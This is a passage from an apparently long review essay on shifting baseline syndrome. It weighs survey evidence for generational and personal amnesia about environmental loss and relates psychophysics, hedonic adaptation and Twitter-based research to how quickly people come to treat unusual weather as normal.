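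All 73 studies also questioned people at a single point in time, so they cannot show that a population's baseline is falling. Older people may know more just because they have had longer to learn. If so, today's 25-year-olds will know as much in 40 years as today's 65-year-olds do, and no knowledge is being lost. Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, raise this possibility about knowledge of useful plants. They reviewed 84 studies that compared age groups and found evidence of the syndrome in 54 per cent. But their test was loose, because it required only that younger people knew less and that someone, possibly the researchers, mentioned that plants were becoming scarcer. Learning with age could explain why younger people know less anywhere, and plants often are becoming scarcer.

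Few of the studies in Soga and Gaston's review had records good enough to check older people's memories. Soga and Gaston think memory illusion probably had little effect, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. Older people are therefore unlikely to have invented the decline, but they could still have exaggerated it.

Soga and Gaston also suspect publication bias, especially in fisheries. Researchers there often set out to find differences between generations, and those who found none may not have published. This might help explain why 22 of 23 results on resource depletion went the expected way. But it could hardly explain the whole pattern, because an even split overall would require 46 unpublished results in which younger people had the higher baseline.

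The review therefore gives good evidence that older people in many countries report more environmental loss than younger people do. It is much less certain whether this is because the young have lost knowledge that the old still have.

### Medicinal plants and fireflies

Two recent field studies had more mixed results. *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) compared two rural communities in Pernambuco, northeastern Brazil, one next to a forest damaged by fire and logging and the other next to a forest guarded by a sugar company. The researchers expected a larger gap between young and old in the community next to the damaged forest.

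The researchers asked residents whether each of ten medicinal trees and shrubs had become more or less available since their childhood or since they first encountered it. In both communities, the answers did not differ significantly by age. This is weak evidence against the syndrome, because the possible answers ("more", "less" or "no change") did not show how large a loss each person had seen. The yes-or-no question to the fishers on Maio had the same limitation. The researchers also had no record of how common the plants used to be.

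Residents' knowledge of the plants did vary with age. Beside the guarded forest, people aged 38 to 77 could name more woody medicinal plants than those aged 18 to 27. Beside the damaged forest, only a few differences between age groups were significant. da Silva and colleagues understate these gaps when they describe knowledge as fairly consistent across ages, but they are right that forest damage did not widen them. One reason may be that many of the plants also grow in people's orchards. With only two communities, it's also impossible to separate the effect of the forest from that of their other differences.

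In *Oral history as a citizen science tool to understand biodiversity loss*, Rivera Ramírez, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) questioned 112 people from three generations about fireflies in Morelia, a Mexican city that has grown 15-fold in area since 1960. Of the 72 who had seen fireflies in the city, 74 per cent thought the insects had become fewer or had disappeared from the usual places. The generations did not differ significantly on this, although older people were more likely to say the fireflies' habitat had changed.

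The lack of a difference may arise because the question about numbers went only to people who had seen fireflies in Morelia. This excluded young people who had never seen any there, who would be the least aware of a loss. There were also no historical counts, so the researchers relied largely on older residents' memories to reconstruct where fireflies used to live.

The Morelia study offers rare evidence on whether people pass their knowledge on. About two-thirds of those asked said they had told family or friends about seeing fireflies. Yet only 17 per cent had ever heard such stories from anyone, and none of these were from the youngest generation. Perhaps people mostly told others of their own age, or the listeners forgot. Either way, older people's reports of sharing their memories are a poor guide to what younger people know.

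Jones describes a study of the Tsimane people of the Bolivian Amazon, in which Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues linked the syndrome to weaker communication between generations as people moved away from traditional farming and religious practices. Younger Tsimane often noticed fewer declines in trees, fish, birds and game than their elders. Again, the researchers lacked local biological records they could match to people's answers.

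### When conditions improve

Baselines should rise where nature is recovering, as they did among the newer lobster fishers in Maine. There is little other evidence of this.

In Soga and Gaston's review, younger people had the higher baseline in only 9 of 77 measures, and most of those differences were not statistically significant. But this is very weak evidence about how common upward shifts are, because almost all the studies took place where conditions were getting worse, and the theory predicts an upward shift only where they are getting better. Soga and Gaston say they cannot tell whether such shifts are rare or whether researchers have seldom looked for or published them.

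Jones found one possible case among the reserve managers. Nuthatches have increased by 257 per cent in England since 1967, and managers with more experience tended to give them a higher conservation priority. They may have remembered when nuthatches were scarce, while newer colleagues saw the present numbers as normal. However, Jones could run this analysis for only four of the six species and found an effect of experience for just one. The targets managers set for nuthatches also did not differ with experience.

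### How much support each kind of amnesia has

The evidence for generational amnesia is moderate among people who live off the land or sea and weaker among the general public. Some of the best evidence comes from the Yangtze, where Turvey and colleagues surveyed nearly 600 people about the baiji, a river dolphin that had died out. According to Jones, people over 40 were significantly more aware that the animal had ever existed. Older people may exaggerate how many fish there used to be, but this finding doesn't depend on such estimates, because the baiji is known to have existed.

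In 2021 Jones counted only four studies that gave empirical evidence of shifting baseline syndrome: the Yangtze study, the Tsimane study, Papworth's study and Jones's own study of garden birds. Researchers have found little sign of the syndrome among conservation professionals, but they have interviewed too few to rule it out.

Surveys have found very little evidence of personal amnesia in any group. Four people in England and one in Finland met the strict test for it, and the higher figure from Yorkshire probably includes guesses. Jones suggests that it may affect individuals rather than whole communities. Researchers could test for it more directly by asking people who were interviewed decades ago what conditions were like then, and comparing their answers with what they said at the time.

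## How perception and feeling adjust to slow change

A young fisher cannot remember what the sea was like before they were born. Personal amnesia is harder to explain, because the person was there. Psychologists have studied several processes that could contribute to it, on timescales from seconds to years. Few involve forgetting. In most, people either fail to detect a change while it happens or come to feel differently about the result, and someone can do both without believing that things were always this way.

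### Steps too small to notice

In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner drew a general law from Ernst Weber's experiments with lifted weights. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person can detect, called the just noticeable difference (ΔI), is a constant fraction (k) of the starting level (I), so ΔI = kI. If k is 0.02, a person can tell 100 g from 102 g, but needs a difference of 20 g at 1,000 g.

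Suppose someone with this sensitivity lifts a 100 g weight again and again, and an experimenter makes it 1 per cent heavier each time. No step reaches 2 per cent, but after 70 steps the weight has roughly doubled, to about 201 g (100 × 1.01^70).

The person misses the doubling only if they compare each weight with the one just before it. If they can lift the original weight again at each step, they will notice at the second step, when the difference reaches 2.01 per cent. Someone who remembers the original only vaguely, and can detect only a departure of 20 per cent or more from it, will notice at the 19th step. Making the steps smaller delays this but can't prevent it. With steps of size s and a smallest detectable departure of m, the person notices after about ln(1+m)/ln(1+s) steps, which is always finite.

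Thresholds are also less sharp than the example suggests. Experimenters usually define the just noticeable difference as the step that people detect on some fixed share of trials, such as three-quarters, so people sometimes detect smaller steps. Legge (1981), in *A power law for contrast discrimination*, wrote the threshold for visual contrast as kC^N, where C is the background contrast. Weber's law is the special case where N is 1. If N is lower, the threshold is a smaller fraction of a strong stimulus than of a weak one, so equal percentage steps become harder to detect as the stimulus declines and easier as it grows.

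The popular version of this argument is the boiling frog, which supposedly stays in slowly heated water until it dies. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs did this if he had removed their brains, while intact frogs tried to get out at about 25 °C. Three years later Heinzmann reported that intact frogs also stayed if the water warmed slowly enough, by less than 0.2 °C a minute. The zoologist Victor Hutchison has since called the legend entirely wrong, because frogs become more active as the water warms and jump out if they can. But he was describing tests that heated the water by about 1.1 °C a minute, so they don't directly contradict Heinzmann. Frogs that jump out at a certain temperature are responding to a fixed limit, like the person who keeps the original weight on the table, but none of these experiments is evidence about people.

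### Missing a change in plain view

People can't see a step below the threshold even when they look straight at it. They also miss changes they could easily see. Before 2000, experiments on change blindness had always hidden the change behind an interruption, such as a blink or a blank screen. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) removed the interruption and made the change gradual.

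The researchers edited photographs so that one object disappeared or changed colour, then made films in which the original dissolved into the edited version over 12 seconds. In the first experiment, half the viewers saw each object appear instead of disappear. Viewers knew to look for a change, and when the film ended they clicked where they thought it had happened. Other groups saw the same pictures with a quarter-second blank screen between them, or with no gap. A further group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what might change.

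| How the picture changed | Objects appearing or disappearing: correct | Colours: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| Across a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Guesses from a single picture | 16% | 20% |

Gradual changes were about as hard to notice as changes hidden by a blank screen. The difference was not significant for objects and only just significant for colours, with 12 people in each group. An object fading in or out looks half transparent, which may have given it away, whereas a colour change has no such odd intermediate stage.

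The figures for gradual changes probably overstate how many the viewers noticed. If people who had missed a colour change still clicked on the right place a fifth of the time, as the guessers did, viewers saw only about 14 per cent of the colour changes. The same correction lowers the figure for objects from 64 to 57 per cent.

Larger changes were no easier to find, even though the altered areas in the object pictures ranged from 0.4 to 9.5 per cent of the image. Viewers could see a change if they happened to be attending to the right part, so they were limited by their attention rather than their eyesight. Telling them to look for a change was not enough, because they did not know where to look. Simons and colleagues suspect that people expect any visible change to draw their attention, so they watch for movement and don't memorise the scene. One woman in a pilot study found a better method.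 She studied the picture at the start, shut her eyes until the film had finished, and compared the final picture with her memory.

Simons and Rensink (2005), in *Change blindness*, warn against concluding that people who miss a change have kept no record of the earlier scene. Many viewers do not notice a building fade out of a photograph over 12 seconds. When they see the first picture again, they realise that the building has gone, because they had stored enough to work out that something was different. Viewers may also remember the earlier scene but never compare it with the later one. In personal amnesia, by contrast, people believe the building was never there.

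Knowledge also affects which changes people see. Simons and Rensink cite a study in which experts on American football were better than novices at spotting meaningful changes to football scenes. Something similar may explain why, in Jones's survey, the people who recognised more garden birds were best at judging which species had declined. Most people are sure they would notice large changes, so they have little reason to check for them.

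### What feels neutral

Over longer periods, people's sense of what is ordinary can change. The psychologist Harry Helson began developing adaptation-level theory in the 1930s to explain colour vision. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces how the theory spread to the rest of psychology and then to economics. Recent experience sets a person's adaptation level, which is the stimulus level that feels neutral to them. A stimulus above that level feels heavy, bright or loud, and one below it feels light, dim or quiet.

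Helson calculated the level as a weighted geometric mean:

A = X^p × B^q × R^r, where p + q + r = 1

X stands for the focal stimuli, the ones the person is judging. B is the background, the other stimuli present at the time, and R is the residual, what the person brings from past experience. The weights p, q and r depend on the task. For brightness, Helson weighted the background three times as heavily as the samples, according to Study Psychology Online's *Methods of adaptation level* (2014).

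Suppose someone judges a set of weights that average 200 g, and past experience has left them with a residual of 100 g. Before each judgement they lift a background weight. Let p be 0.5, q 0.3 and r 0.2. If the background weight is 200 g, the adaptation level is 174 g and a 200 g weight feels slightly heavy. If the background weight is 800 g, the level rises to 264 g and the same 200 g weight feels light.

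The residual, the effect of past experience, slows adaptation. If the experimenter doubles both the weights being judged and a 200 g background weight, the adaptation level rises by only 74 per cent, because the old experience still counts. The new weights therefore feel heavier than the old ones did. The residual must also double before 400 g feels the way 200 g used to.

Critics objected that people might only be using words differently. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) describes how S. S. Stevens made this argument in 1958. Someone who calls the same weight "very heavy" among light weights and "very light" among heavy ones may feel the same thing both times and only be adjusting the rating scale to fit the set.

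Relabelling can't explain all adaptation, because some of it makes people better at telling similar stimuli apart. Webster (2014) explains that vision does this by recentring itself on the average level of its surroundings. The evidence for pain is less clear. Frederick and Loewenstein report an experiment in which injured veterans held a finger in water at 48 °C. Those with severe past injuries took 10.1 seconds to call it painful and kept the finger in for 58 seconds, compared with 4.7 and 27 seconds for those with milder injuries. The severely injured veterans may have felt less pain, or they may have had a different idea of how much pain a person should put up with.

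For shifting baselines, the objection matters more in surveys that ask fishers to rate a catch than in those that ask for kilograms or baskets. An old fisher and a young one who both call today's catch "good" may mean different things by the word. But a change in what people call a good catch may itself be the shift that researchers want to measure.

A second criticism concerns Helson's use of the average. Allen Parducci proposed that people judge something by its position between the extremes they have in mind and by its rank among the other cases. Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate this with a salesman who earns $0, $95, $100, $100 and $90 on five successive days. The last day looks good by range, because $90 is well above the $50 midpoint, but poor by rank, because it is below the median. Researchers test the two theories by varying how often different values occur while keeping the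 mean the same, which should leave judgements unchanged if Helson was right. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) reports that such experiments have given strong evidence that rank matters.

In Parducci's theory, a single extreme experience can affect judgements for a long time, because it marks one end of the range. He pointed to the memoirs of Russian émigrés who had lost their fortunes in 1917. Decades later they still felt poor, because they measured everything against their old wealth. A fisher who once landed 25 groupers in a day might similarly keep a high baseline.

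### How fast the neutral point moves

Neither theory gives an explicit role to time. Economists and psychologists have often used a simple model that does, in which people close a fixed share of the gap between their adaptation level and current conditions in each period:

new level = a × last period's conditions + (1 − a) × old level

If a is 1, people compare everything with the previous period, as in the first version of the lifted-weights example. If a is 0, they keep the same standard forever. Real people presumably fall in between.

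The fishing village shows how the speed of a decline matters. Suppose the catch falls steadily from 100 baskets to 40 over fifty years, or 1.2 baskets a year, and the old fisher's adaptation level starts at 100. The table shows how many baskets the catch falls short of what feels normal. The last two columns show what would happen if the catch fell to 40 all at once.

| Share of the gap closed each year (a) | After 50 years of slow decline | In the year of a sudden fall | Ten years after a sudden fall |
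|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 60 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 60 | less than 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 60 | 0 |

In a steady decline, the shortfall settles at the yearly loss divided by a. With a at 0.1, the fisher never feels more than 12 baskets short, however long the decline lasts. The sudden fall feels five times as bad at first, although the catch ends up at the same level. Creeping normality of this kind doesn't require forgetting, since the fisher may still know that the catch used to be 100.

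But the shortfall persists as long as the catch keeps falling. If the model is right, people in a slow decline should feel mildly and permanently dissatisfied, but their discontent won't grow in line with the loss. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein have proposed that people may also adapt more slowly to losses than to gains. If so, people would feel a decline more strongly than an equal improvement.

Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish a moving adaptation level from desensitisation, in which people stop caring much about differences. Their example is a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. At first the prisoner is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would hardly seem better. After getting used to the small cell, the prisoner is less unhappy and wants the larger one more. People whose baseline has moved can therefore still object strongly to the next loss, while desensitised people are less likely to.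 Researchers could not tell the two groups apart from satisfaction ratings alone.

### Getting used to worse conditions

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's theory to happiness in a 1971 essay, "Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society". If people judge their lives against their recent past, a lasting improvement or loss should affect their happiness only until they get used to it. Psychologists use the term hedonic adaptation for the return of reported well-being towards its earlier level after such a change.

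In a famous 1978 study, Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 other people for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, yet many later readers took the study as evidence that people adapt to almost anything, and an influential 1984 review reported no difference between the groups.

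The study could not have shown adaptation anyway, because the researchers interviewed each person once and did not know how happy anyone had been before. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) adds that many of the lottery prizes were modest and that nobody has replicated the result. Better studies have since found that lottery winners are happier than other people.

In panel studies, researchers question the same people year after year, so they can follow someone through a job loss or the onset of a disability. Life satisfaction falls when people lose their jobs, stays low while they are out of work, and recovers when they find a job, so people do not simply get used to unemployment. They also don't feel better as unemployment goes on or become unusually happy in a new job, both of which we would expect if they judged their lives mainly against the recent past. Most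 of the effect seems to come from lost income. Some early studies found a lasting drop in life satisfaction even after people returned to work, but Replication Index reports that better-controlled studies did not confirm this.

The evidence on disability is more mixed. In 2007 Richard Lucas found moderate to large falls in life satisfaction in German and British panels, with little recovery. Many people in his data were older and in declining health, which would hide some adaptation, so he may have underestimated how much younger people recover. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found more recovery. They estimated that people regained about 30 to 50 per cent of the well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was, which still leaves at least half of the loss in place.

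People also often fail to get used to noise. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a survey in which residents near a new highway were as irritated 16 months after it opened as they had been after four months, and the share who thought they would never adjust rose from 30 to 52 per cent. In another study, first-year students became more annoyed by dormitory noise as the year went on. These studies date from the 1970s and 1980s, but the 2026 review also lists living near an airport, a noisy street or noisy neighbours among the conditions that can lower well-being.

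People adapt to some bad conditions. Most studies of prisoners find that they cope better after a difficult start. Many prisoners find prison harder to bear again as release approaches, presumably because they begin to compare it with freedom. Prisoners' own reports can miss harm. In one study, inmates in more crowded prisons had higher blood pressure but did not report more anxiety, hostility or depression.

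People can return to their usual level of happiness and still be aware of what changed. In a randomised experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with life rose at first, but the gain disappeared within about 28 months, while their satisfaction with their housing stayed higher. Replication Index suggests that people stop thinking about their housing when they rate their lives in general, but still judge it sensibly when asked about it. If losses work the same way, a survey of general well-being could show no effect of a decline that people would readily describe if asked directly.

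The same review describes a 2014 study by Bogart, who compared people born with a mobility disability with people who had acquired one. Those born with it were more satisfied with their lives, and whether people had ever lived without a disability mattered more than how long they had lived with one. One explanation is that people form their idea of a good life early and find it hard to revise. This resembles Kahn's argument about childhood and nature, and it would help to explain why surveys find more generational than personal amnesia. People may keep the standard they formed early even after decades of worse conditions, while people born later never form that standard.

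### From seconds to decades

Viewers found 31 per cent of the colour changes, but we cannot use this figure to calculate how many fishers would overlook a 2 per cent annual fall in their catch. Viewers had 12 seconds with one picture, while fishers have years and can count their baskets and talk to other people. However, catches also vary from season to season, and the photographs had no such variation. Weber's law cannot be applied to catches either, because telling 50 baskets from 49 does not depend on sensory limits.

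The need for a comparison probably does carry over. In both cases a person can miss each step and still notice the total change by looking at an earlier state. Someone who returns to a river after twenty years abroad is much like the woman who shut her eyes, and may notice more of the change than people who never left. Researchers could test this by comparing returning emigrants with people who stayed, and by showing both groups old photographs.

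Findings on hedonic adaptation need less extrapolation, because panel studies follow people for years in their ordinary lives. But these studies mostly concern sudden events, and someone who loses a job can see that the neighbours still have theirs. When a whole society declines together, nobody has better-off neighbours, so people might adapt more fully than the studies suggest. The residents beside the highway are a reason to doubt this, since the noise reached all of them and they did not get used to it.

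Progressive illness is a closer parallel to slow decline. Frederick and Loewenstein found less evidence of adaptation to multiple sclerosis and rheumatoid arthritis than to stable disabilities. They point out that people may well be adapting, but too slowly to keep up with the disease. The model with the fixed speed a would also produce this shortfall, which lasts as long as conditions keep getting worse. But people feel an illness every day, whereas most have no such direct contact with a fish stock.

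None of these experiments and panels shows people coming to believe that the past was like the present. That error most likely comes from how people reconstruct their memories. Frederick and Loewenstein cite 1989 work by Michael Ross suggesting that people's memories of their own past partly reflect their theories about how things change. Someone who assumes that the river has always been much the same could work backwards from today's river and sincerely misremember the old one, which would be personal amnesia. Assuming that everything gets worse would instead make a person prone to memory illusion.

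The speed a is also unknown for most conditions that matter to a society. To estimate it, researchers need a condition that varies, a record of that condition, and evidence of how people reacted at the time. Fisheries rarely provide all three, but weather does, because weather stations record temperature and people comment on it on social media.

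## How quickly unusual weather comes to seem normal

People who live through repeated hot summers may stop finding them unusual. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Americans' Twitter posts to estimate how fast this happens. They concluded that people judge the weather mainly against what they experienced two to eight years earlier.

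### Using tweets to measure surprise

The researchers collected the 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted with a location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a tweet as being about weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and checked this method by reading 6,000 tweets. They used the number of weather tweets in each county each week to measure remarkability, which is how much people comment on a condition, and took this as a sign of how unusual the condition seemed.

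They then compared each week's temperature with the same county's average for that week of the year in 1981–1990, the earliest decade in their temperature data. If a county's highs in a mid-November week averaged 10°C in that decade and 13°C in 2015, the 2015 week had an anomaly of +3°C.

Counties differ in much more than temperature, so the researchers controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users. They also removed fixed differences between counties, each state's usual seasonal pattern and nationwide changes from year to year. The remaining variation came from uneven warming since the 1980s. Some counties have warmed more than others, and a county's winters may have changed much more than its summers.

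People tweeted more about a temperature when it was unusual for the place and season. In mild weather, at around 22°C, they tweeted equally about unusual warmth and unusual cold. At the extremes, they tweeted most about cold weeks that were colder than usual and hot weeks that were hotter than usual. Where the previous five years had been warmer than the 1980s, people tweeted less about warm weather and more about cold.

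### How far back people compare

Moore and colleagues used a distributed lag model to find out which past years people were comparing the weather with. The model relates the number of weather tweets to the current anomaly and those of the previous 15 years. If people expect the weather they have had recently, a cold week should draw less comment in places where the same week was also cold a few years ago.

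The researchers estimated the model separately for the coldest and hottest quarters of their sample, and in the hottest quarter they kept only weeks with a relative humidity above 80 per cent. In the cold weeks, a temperature 3°C below the 1980s average at first drew extra comment. Cold anomalies from two to eight years earlier reduced comment, and after about five cold years in a row they cancelled out the increase. Hot, humid weather became unremarkable even faster, but those estimates were less precise.

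The tweets cover less than three years, so the researchers could not observe a county losing interest over five or eight years. They compared places and seasons with different weather histories, then added up the effects of separate past years to estimate the effect of a long run of unusual weather. Hyde and Albarracín (2023) describe the result in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* as a fall in the volume of conversation during the study, but the controls would have removed any nationwide trend of that kind.

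The figure of two to eight years also comes from the cold weeks. Moore and colleagues chose them because the estimates were more precise and implied slower adjustment, so any error should understate how quickly people get used to heat. The choice is reasonable, but it means the evidence is weakest for hot weather, which matters most for global warming. When they included hot weeks with lower humidity, the initial effect shrank and the uncertainty became large.

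A sample with many recent arrivals could also make people's memories look shorter than they are, because someone who moved to a county three years ago has no memory of its weather six years ago.

### Less comment but no less discomfort

People might stop commenting on extreme temperatures because they have adapted, perhaps by buying an air conditioner, and the heat or cold no longer bothers them. Or they might be just as uncomfortable but no longer surprised. To tell these apart, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that contained no weather words. They used two standard programs that give text a positive and a negative score, and subtracted the negative score from the positive.

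Unusually cold weeks in cold weather and unusually hot weeks in humid heat made tweets more negative. This effect showed no sign of fading after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the weather. Moore said in UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather* that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it".

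People's expectations changed but their feelings did not, so this is not hedonic adaptation. Residents near the new highway likewise remained irritated by the noise. But the tone of public posts is a rough measure of how people feel. In *Come Rain or Shine*, Sansone (2026) used a large British household survey and found mostly no significant change in happiness, sleep or other measures of well-being in the month after extreme temperatures. The two findings are compatible if a hot week spoils people's mood only while it lasts.

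More recent Twitter data do not settle whether people adapt. According to *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024), extreme heat worsened the tone of posts in 2023 by 53 per cent more than the average for 2006–2022. But to get this figure, the researchers estimated a single response to heat and applied it to each year's temperatures, so they would have found a worsening in a very hot year even if people had begun to adapt.

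### Why a moving baseline hides steady change

Suppose the temperature starts at T₀ and rises by g degrees a year, so that after t years it is T₀ + gt. People compare it with an average of earlier years, giving the weather of k years ago a weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1. Their baseline is then

Σ w_k × [T₀ + g(t − k)] = T₀ + g(t − L)

where L = Σ w_k × k is the average age of the weather they remember. The felt anomaly is the actual temperature minus this baseline:

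(T₀ + gt) − (T₀ + gt − gL) = g × L

As with the loss a fisher sees in a steady decline, how much warmer than normal the present feels does not depend on the number of years, t. If g is 0.03°C a year and L is 5 years, the present feels 0.15°C warmer than normal after 10 years, when the true warming is 0.3°C. It feels the same 0.15°C warmer after 80 years, when the true warming is 2.4°C.

| Warming per year (g) | Felt anomaly if L = 5 | Felt anomaly if L = 15 | True change after 80 years |
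|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01°C | 0.05°C | 0.15°C | 0.8°C |
| 0.03°C | 0.15°C | 0.45°C | 2.4°C |
| 0.06°C | 0.30°C | 0.90°C | 4.8°C |

Someone who compared the weather with the average of the previous 30 years would have an L of roughly 15. Even that person would feel less than a fifth of the change after 80 years.

If the weather of each year from two to eight years ago counted equally, L would be exactly 5. Moore and colleagues found that the weather of two to four years ago counts for more than the rest, so L is probably a little lower. In the earlier model, where people close a fixed share a of the gap each year, L equals 1/a. An L of 5 therefore corresponds to an a of 0.2, and the Twitter estimate implies that a is probably slightly higher.

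If warming happens twice as fast, the present feels twice as far from normal, so people may be more likely to notice 2°C of warming over 30 years than over 100. If people's sense of normal gives equal weight to each year from two to eight years ago, a sudden jump of 2.4°C would feel like the full 2.4°C for two years, then fade until it felt normal eight years after the jump. If steady warming stopped, temperatures would also seem normal within eight years, even though they had not returned to their old level.

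Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to 40 climate simulations of the continental United States up to 2100, which assumed very high emissions. The anomalies became very large relative to a fixed 1981–2010 baseline but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline. An average of 26 per cent of years felt cooler than normal by the moving baseline.

That percentage depends on the size of the felt anomaly relative to ordinary variation between years. If the yearly figures follow a bell curve, 26 per cent implies an average felt anomaly of about 0.64 standard deviations. Halving the rate of warming would halve this to 0.32, and about 37 per cent of years would then feel cool. On this model, slower warming is harder to notice, though it does less damage in any given year.

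The projections assume that people will continue to judge what is normal as they did in 2014–2016, even at temperatures far outside the range of the data. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people may react differently to such heat. They also studied only average temperatures, and think people may find storms, droughts, wildfires and floods harder to get used to.

### Whether people who stop commenting also stop noticing

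The researchers infer from these projections that the warming the public notices may be hard to distinguish from zero throughout the century. This assumes that what people tweet about is a good guide to what they notice. Twitter users are not a random sample of Americans, and Moore said the study mainly represents adults between 20 and 50, according to EcoWatch's *Do You Remember Normal Weather?*. The study therefore provides little evidence about older people, who have the longest memories.

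A bigger problem is that people comment on what is new. Someone may stop tweeting about hot Julys while still knowing that July was cooler when they were a child. The tweets weren't answers to questions about the past, so the study can't show that anyone had forgotten it. This may be why Moore and colleagues found such a short baseline while surveys of birdwatchers and villagers found so little personal amnesia.

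Recent surveys suggest that Americans can talk less about warming without becoming less concerned. In April 2026, 17 per cent of adults said they heard people they knew talk about global warming at least once a month, down from a high of 25 per cent a few years earlier, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities. The share who heard about it in the media at least once a month had fallen from 57 to 39 per cent. Yet Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that 44 per cent worried about it "a great deal" in March 2026, close to the record of 46 per cent in 2020 and well above the 25 per cent of 2011.

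Most Americans also know that the climate is warming. In the April survey, 68 per cent thought global warming was happening and 16 per cent thought it was not. In the previous wave of *Climate Change in the American Mind*, in autumn 2025, 72 per cent thought it was happening, but the difference is small enough to be sampling error. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), only 12 per cent said there was no solid evidence of warming, and opinion about its causes had changed little since 2016. The share who told Gallup they expected global warming to threaten their way of life, however, rose from 25 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent in 2026.

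These results are compatible with the moving baseline, because people can learn about warming without feeling it. Only 46 per cent of adults in the April survey said they had personally experienced its effects, so at least 22 per cent believe in global warming but do not think they have felt it themselves.

### Politics, news and the weather itself

Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think extreme weather is worse today than in the past?* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of adults think extreme weather has become more frequent. The figure was 85 per cent among Democrats and 49 per cent among Republicans, with a wide gap in every region. People in the same region have roughly the same weather, so differences in experience can hardly explain the gap. The parties have also diverged in how much they worry. In Gallup's data, the average share of Democrats who worry a great deal rose from 49 per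 cent in 2009–2016 to 69 per cent since, while the share of Republicans fell from 15 to 11 per cent.

Older people are not consistently more likely than younger people to recognise warming, even though they have lived through much more of it and can remember an earlier climate. Among Republicans, 31 per cent of those aged 65 and over told Pew Research Center that there was no solid evidence of warming, compared with 10 per cent of those under 30. Democrats' views on the cause of warming did not differ by age. In most of the climate studies that Soga and Gaston reviewed, older people reported more change than younger people, but those studies mainly covered farmers and others who work outdoors.

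News can give people a much longer baseline than their own memory. Hyde and Albarracín tested this with record heat days, when a place reaches its highest temperature ever recorded for that calendar date. People can't tell that a day is a record unless they hear about it, and whether a hot day breaks a record depends partly on luck. In Philadelphia, three days at 100°F would break no daily records in the first week of July but would break three in the last week.

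The researchers compared records going back to 1949 with a survey of 1,605 Americans at the end of 2022. The more record days a county had had, the more likely its residents were to say that heat across the country was worse than in previous years, even after the researchers controlled for how hot it had been. The effect was small. An average of 7.2 record days shifted people's answers by about 0.06 points on a five-point scale, and it took 16 such days to match the difference between a Democrat and an independent. Record days had no significant effect on whether people believed in climate change.

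The media probably also affect how much people worry after unusual weather. Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak (2026), in *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern*, combined opinion surveys from 22 European countries with 1.2 million online news articles from 2014 to 2019. News outlets covered climate change more when temperatures were unusually high, and more coverage in national outlets was followed by more concern. Coverage in regional outlets had no significant effect. If editors also lose interest in recurring heat, the news could reinforce a shifting baseline instead of correcting it. Moore and colleagues estimate that media organisations sent less than 5 per cent of the tweets in their sample, but they could not rule out that news coverage influenced what other users tweeted about.

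The weather still seems to have some influence on climate opinion. Gallup found large majorities reporting an unusually warm winter in 2012, 2016 and 2017, and each time the share who worried a great deal was at least five points higher than the year before. But these are only three winters, and two of them fell around the 2016 presidential election. Hyde and Albarracín cite a review of 73 papers on weather and climate opinion in which many studies found no effect, especially those with the best methods for identifying causes.

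### Other estimates of how long people remember

No one appears to have directly replicated the estimate of two to eight years. Moore and colleagues compared counties and found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual recent temperatures were against the moving baseline, even after controlling for total warming since the 1980s. They describe this as an initial result that needs more work.

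Kaufmann, Mann and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial heterogeneity of climate change as an experiential basis for skepticism*, found that older weather matters too. Local changes in climate, measured at weather stations across the United States, helped to explain where more people believed in global warming. The relationship was weaker in areas that had seen more record lows than record highs since 2005, which suggests that people give extra weight to recent years but do not ignore everything before them. However, they studied belief, which may change more slowly than surprise.

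Sansone followed the same British people over time, which the Twitter researchers could not do. Extreme heat in the previous month raised an index of climate beliefs by about 3 per cent of its average, and the effect disappeared within two to three months. That is much shorter than two to eight years, but it measures how long a single hot spell keeps people's attention, not how far back they look when judging what is normal.

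Over about six years, people who experienced the most hot spells gained roughly 2 points less on a 100-point belief scale than similar people who experienced none, though belief rose in every group, by a little over 5 points on average. Sansone favors motivated reasoning as the explanation, in which people play down a threat that makes them anxious, because the effect was strongest among homeowners and those who were already concerned. A moving baseline might also contribute, since people used to hot spells would find the latest one less surprising. But neither explanation deserves much weight, because the difference appears only after statistical adjustment. The raw gains were 5.4 points for people with no hot spells and 5.3 for those with the most.

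### Which failure of noticing the tweets reveal

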